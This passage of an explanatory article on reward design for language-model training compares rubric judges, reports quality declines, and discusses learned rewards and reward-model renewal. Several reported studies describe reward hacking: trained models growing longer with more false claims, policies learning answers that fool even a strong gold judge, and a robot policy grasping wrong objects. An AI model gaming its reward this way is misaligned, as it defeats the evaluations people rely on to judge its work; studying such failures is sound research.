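| Wrong new credits, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |
| HealthBench, a separate medical test | Peaked at 0.293, then fell | Still rising at the end, at 0.316 |
| Change in overall quality, medical | −2.26 | −0.95 |
| Change in overall quality, science | −1.65 | −0.31 |

The weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits, but both judges made similar kinds of mistakes. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, inferred claims the answer didn't make, or accepted a related idea in place of the required one.

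The strong judge reduced these errors, but overall quality still fell. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it. Its ratings for completeness rose by 1.07 points, while those for factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

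The content of the rubrics suggests why. Criteria for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. It is easier to list the facts an answer should mention than all the ways it could mislead. During training, the answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

This explanation rests on correlations, since Mahmoud and colleagues didn't retrain the model with different weights. They also ran each configuration only once and used a panel of models instead of doctors. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) offers some support from an experiment that changed the reward. Its method aims for precision as well as coverage of the rubric. On medical prompts, it raised the trained model's win rate from 10.6% to 68.0% with judges that saw no rubric.

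The damage from rubric training also depends on the subject. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compared a model's answers before and after rubric training, using two judges that saw no rubric. For clinical consultations, both preferred the answers from before training, one in about two-thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all. They disagreed about science, and both preferred the answers from after training for dialogue and writing.

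Even a strong outside judge may miss the problem. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which policies trained against reasoning judges learned to produce answers that also fooled the gold judge. One policy reached a win rate of 89.6% on a creative writing benchmark.

### When there is nothing to check

A learned reward is useful because much of what people ask for has no answer key. In OpenAI's sample of prompts for InstructGPT, 76% asked for text generation, brainstorming, chat, rewriting or summaries. Lambert's example is explaining opportunity cost in economics, where a good response must be clear, complete and helpful as well as accurate.

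A developer who avoids learned rewards has to leave requests whose answers can't be checked automatically out of reinforcement learning, or reward something else. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was strong at reasoning, but its text was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. It also did less well at writing and open-ended questions. DeepSeek added preference training to DeepSeek-R1 partly to improve these abilities.

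A small amount of expert judgement can guide an entire training run. For the task of rewriting search questions, described earlier, Bansal and colleagues asked experts to grade about 100 rewrites and explain their grades, then turned the explanations into a rubric with four criteria. A language model applied this rubric throughout training.

| Method | Answer found in the top three results |
|---|---|
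| Original question, no rewriting | 71.9% |
| Trained with a binary reward | 68.0% |
| Trained with a graded retrieval reward | 71.9% |
| Trained with the retrieval reward and expert rubric | 74.0% |

The graded retrieval reward gave a training signal in far more groups than the binary reward did, but it only matched the result of leaving the question unchanged. Adding the rubric improved the results but hardly changed the share of groups with a signal, so the improvement probably came from what the experts' criteria rewarded. Two judges not used in training also gave the resulting answers higher scores. A program could partly check this task by looking for the known answer in the retrieved text.

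Researchers also use learned judges for robot tasks that lack a programmed check. Liang and colleagues cite a study in which training against a fixed learned reward led to more successful attempts, but also to more attempts in which the robot handled the wrong object. In their own tests of 27 evaluators, the best ranked finished attempts well enough to select good ones, but were less reliable at giving credit during an attempt. They conclude that the harder a policy is optimised against a reward, the more accurate the reward needs to be.

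Developers can also renew the reward model as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by dividing a total distance d into k equal rounds, each with a reward model trained on fresh comparisons. If a and b stay the same, each round adds (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)), and the total is

d(a − b log d) + bd log k.

With b = 0.25, d = 2 and four rounds, the extra gain is 0.69. The calculation, which Gao and colleagues didn't test, assumes that distances add up across rounds and that every new reward model is as good as the first. People also have to make new comparisons for each round.
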